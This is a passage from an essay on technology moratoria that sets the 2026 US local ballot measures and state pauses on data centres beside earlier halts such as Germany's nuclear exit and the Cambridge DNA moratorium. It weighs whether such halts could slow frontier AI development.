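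A rough calculation supports them. In 2016 Japan's government expected Fukushima to cost about 21.5 trillion yen, then around 175 billion euros. Even if the closures cost 3 billion euros a year, the low figure, they would pay for themselves only if they prevented an accident of that size every 58 years. For the study's ten or so reactors, that is one accident per 600 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 years in total and had two accidents on that scale, or one per 7,000 years. An accident in crowded Germany might cost more than Fukushima, but at that rate it would have to cost about 12 times as much for the closures to pay for themselves.

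So Germany judged badly even by the evidence of the time, since researchers already knew in 2011 that coal smoke was deadly. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that behavioural biases played a part. People saw the explosions at Fukushima on television, but death certificates don't list power stations as a cause. People who would die because a cure came late would be just as hard to identify, so accelerationists can fairly cite Germany as a warning. Germany also decided in a hurry, unlike Cambridge, where residents spent months hearing both sides. Much of the harm came from replacing nuclear power with coal, and Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

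### The votes on data centres

In 2025 and 2026 Americans began to stop data centres, a physical part of the AI industry. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, as they had in six earlier votes that year. The table gives some of the results, from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One* (2026).

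| Place | Proposed limit | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California (June) | Ban on all data centres | 86% |
| Granville, Ohio | Ban on all data centres | 82% |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | 67% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Citywide vote on any project above 20 megawatts, or using a lot of land or water | 55% |
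| Harwood, North Dakota | Independent reviews and hearings for large industrial projects | about 25% |

Overall, 77 per cent of about 266,000 votes favoured restrictions on data centres, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. These voters were a small part of the electorate, and they were self-selected, because most of these places had a project nearby. Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners. In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026)).

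Elected officials have acted too. In July, New York became the first state to pause new data centres, for one year, according to CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide temporary ban on new data centers*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. When legislators in New Mexico proposed a moratorium that month, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and legislators were discussing a pause of perhaps 18 months (KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026)).

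Hardly any of these measures mentions how fast AI should advance. Voters in Ohio worried most about electricity bills, according to WVXU, followed by noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that Angela Huffman, who helped to organise the campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI. Austin Baurichter, who wants to ban large data centres throughout Ohio, is more hostile, but his concern was water rather than superintelligence. He told WVXU that he would give up some of his internet connection so that people could have drinking water (*2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

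Asking what would satisfy each group makes their motives easier to tell apart. New Mexico's legislators want data centres to pay for their own energy. A company that did so, and used little water, could build there and train its next model as fast as before. A column in The Progressive calls instead for a moratorium on computing capacity for the largest frontier models until there are enforceable safety standards. A quieter cooling system would not meet that demand. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so some voters probably had both aims, but the ballots don't show how many.

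### Did the building go elsewhere?

Much of the building continued. WVXU found that Ohio projects with permits or already under construction would largely proceed. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state laws often protect existing approvals, and that owners of finished data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. Such limits may therefore help the companies that built first.

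Many halts are also short. State law limited the moratorium that Moreno Valley, California, adopted in November to 45 days at first (KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026)). The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that permanent bans would almost certainly fail in court as illegal bans on a lawful use of land, which is why many officials prefer moratoria.

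Some projects have moved. *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) reports that the developer of a 280-megawatt campus in Harwood, the one town that voted against new limits, first considered building it in nearby Fargo. Construction began less than a month after Harwood residents heard about the project. Before they voted, a councilman warned that new rules might lead the developer to take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the town. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a campus called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer redesigned the cooling and continued the project outside the city limits.

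It is too early to measure how much capacity moves this way, but relocation can undo most of a local halt's effect. If towns blocked a fifth of planned capacity and developers rebuilt four-fifths of that elsewhere, the total would fall by only 4 per cent. When a whole state pauses building, developers have fewer places to go, though they can still build abroad.

Moving a data centre elsewhere satisfies residents who object to the noise, but it doesn't help people who fear superintelligence, because a model trained in the next state or country is just as dangerous.

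### What makes AI harder to stop

Most of the earlier halts also dealt with local harm. Austrians could prevent an accident at Zwentendorf even if other countries kept nuclear power, and Americans could avoid sonic booms whatever the French did over the Atlantic. Cambridge was different, since a dangerous microbe would have crossed the city boundary. Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. If the danger had been real, the city's moratorium would have given its residents little protection.

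A halt in one country can sometimes slow a technology everywhere, because losing a large market makes the technology less profitable for foreign companies too. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Concorde could still fly to New York over the sea, but it could not cross the country at supersonic speed, which ruled out some of the most valuable routes for airlines considering buying one. The United States could do something similar with AI because it has most of the world's computing capacity and many of the customers, but China could still train models for its own market.

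The small number of frontier AI developers is in some ways encouraging. There are more of them than the one company Congress had to stop or the one plant Austria had to stop, but far fewer than the laboratories that could do genetic research in 1976. The number will not stay small if better algorithms make training cheap.

Officials could also see most of what they stopped. Nuclear plants are too large to hide, and protesters easily found the Swiss field trials. Data centres are just as visible, but from the outside a building used to train a new frontier model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. A ban on using AI to do AI research would be more like the Cambridge moratorium, which relied on scientists at two universities to comply. They did, but they had much less to gain from cheating than an AI company would.

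Giving up most of these technologies also meant losing fairly little. The airliner would probably have lost money, and Swiss farmers had little use for the crops. Germany gave up something valuable, but the cost was spread so widely that few people noticed it. AI companies and their investors would notice the cost of a halt immediately, and they can spend heavily to prevent or reverse one. But the side that spends more does not always win. An activist group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns against data centres by about 100 to 1.

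None of the five halts deprived a government of a weapon it wanted. Genetic engineering did have military uses, and efforts to restrain those failed badly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Within two years it had set up a secret programme that went on to engineer deadlier microbes, while scientists in Cambridge were waiting for local residents to decide what research was safe. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors defected in 1989.
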